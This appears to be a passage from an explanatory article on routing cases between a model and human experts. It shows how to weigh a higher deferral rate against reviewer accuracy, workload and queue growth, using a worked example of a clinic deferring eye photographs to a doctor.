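In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions answered by a language model, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could finish each case before the next arrived. When experts were slower, a router that didn't account for the queue performed much worse. The method relies on the mix of questions and the model's accuracy at each level staying the same while it learns, so a second shift could leave it with outdated estimates. It also doesn't account for experts' mistakes, which may become more common if a long queue makes them hurry.

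### What to measure before raising the deferral rate

A higher deferral rate affects the cases that people already handle as well as the new ones. Let n_old be the number of cases now deferred and n_new the number that would be added. Let a be the reviewer's accuracy at the present rate and a′ the accuracy at the higher rate, which for simplicity is the same for old and new cases. If the model is right on a share m of the added cases and each deferral costs c, the benefit of the change is

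benefit = n_new · (a′ − m − c) − n_old · (a − a′)

Suppose a clinic defers 100 of every 1,000 photographs to a doctor and considers deferring 200. The model is right on 80% of the added photographs, the doctor is currently right on 90% of those deferred, and c is 0.05. If the doctor stayed at 90%, the change would be equivalent to 5 fewer errors per 1,000 photographs. If the extra work lowered the doctor's accuracy to 86%, the change would be equivalent to 3 more. The doctor would still be more accurate than the model on the added photographs, but after accounting for c, that gain would be smaller than the loss on the first 100.

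The earlier break-even condition therefore needs a′, but records from the present deferral rate give only a. The clinic can estimate a′ by running the higher rate for a trial period and mixing in photographs that have confirmed diagnoses and that the doctor cannot tell apart from the rest. These photographs should come with the same information as a deferred case, without the model's answer. With 200 of them early in the working day and 200 late, a fall from 90% to 80% would be detectable, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. Detecting a fall of 4 points, which was enough to reverse the decision above, would take well over 1,000 photographs in each period.

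The known photographs should come from the new camera or patient group and resemble the cases the router would add at the higher rate. They should also have roughly the same share of diseased eyes as the deferred cases, because a different share could itself change the doctor's answers. The clinic should count missed disease and false alarms separately. In the galaxy experiment, the average of the two class accuracies barely changed while errors shifted from one class to the other, and such a shift could be harmful in a screening programme.

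Running the model on the same photographs shows how often the doctor corrects its mistakes and how often the doctor overturns a right answer. The difference between these two rates is the doctor's advantage. If several doctors share the work, each needs at least a rough separate estimate.

The clinic also needs to measure reading time again. If photographs from the new camera take 9 minutes each instead of 6, the doctor can read fewer than 7 an hour instead of 10. At a deferral rate of 20%, the queue would then grow by more than two photographs every hour, whereas a clinic that planned with the old reading time would expect diagnoses within about an hour.
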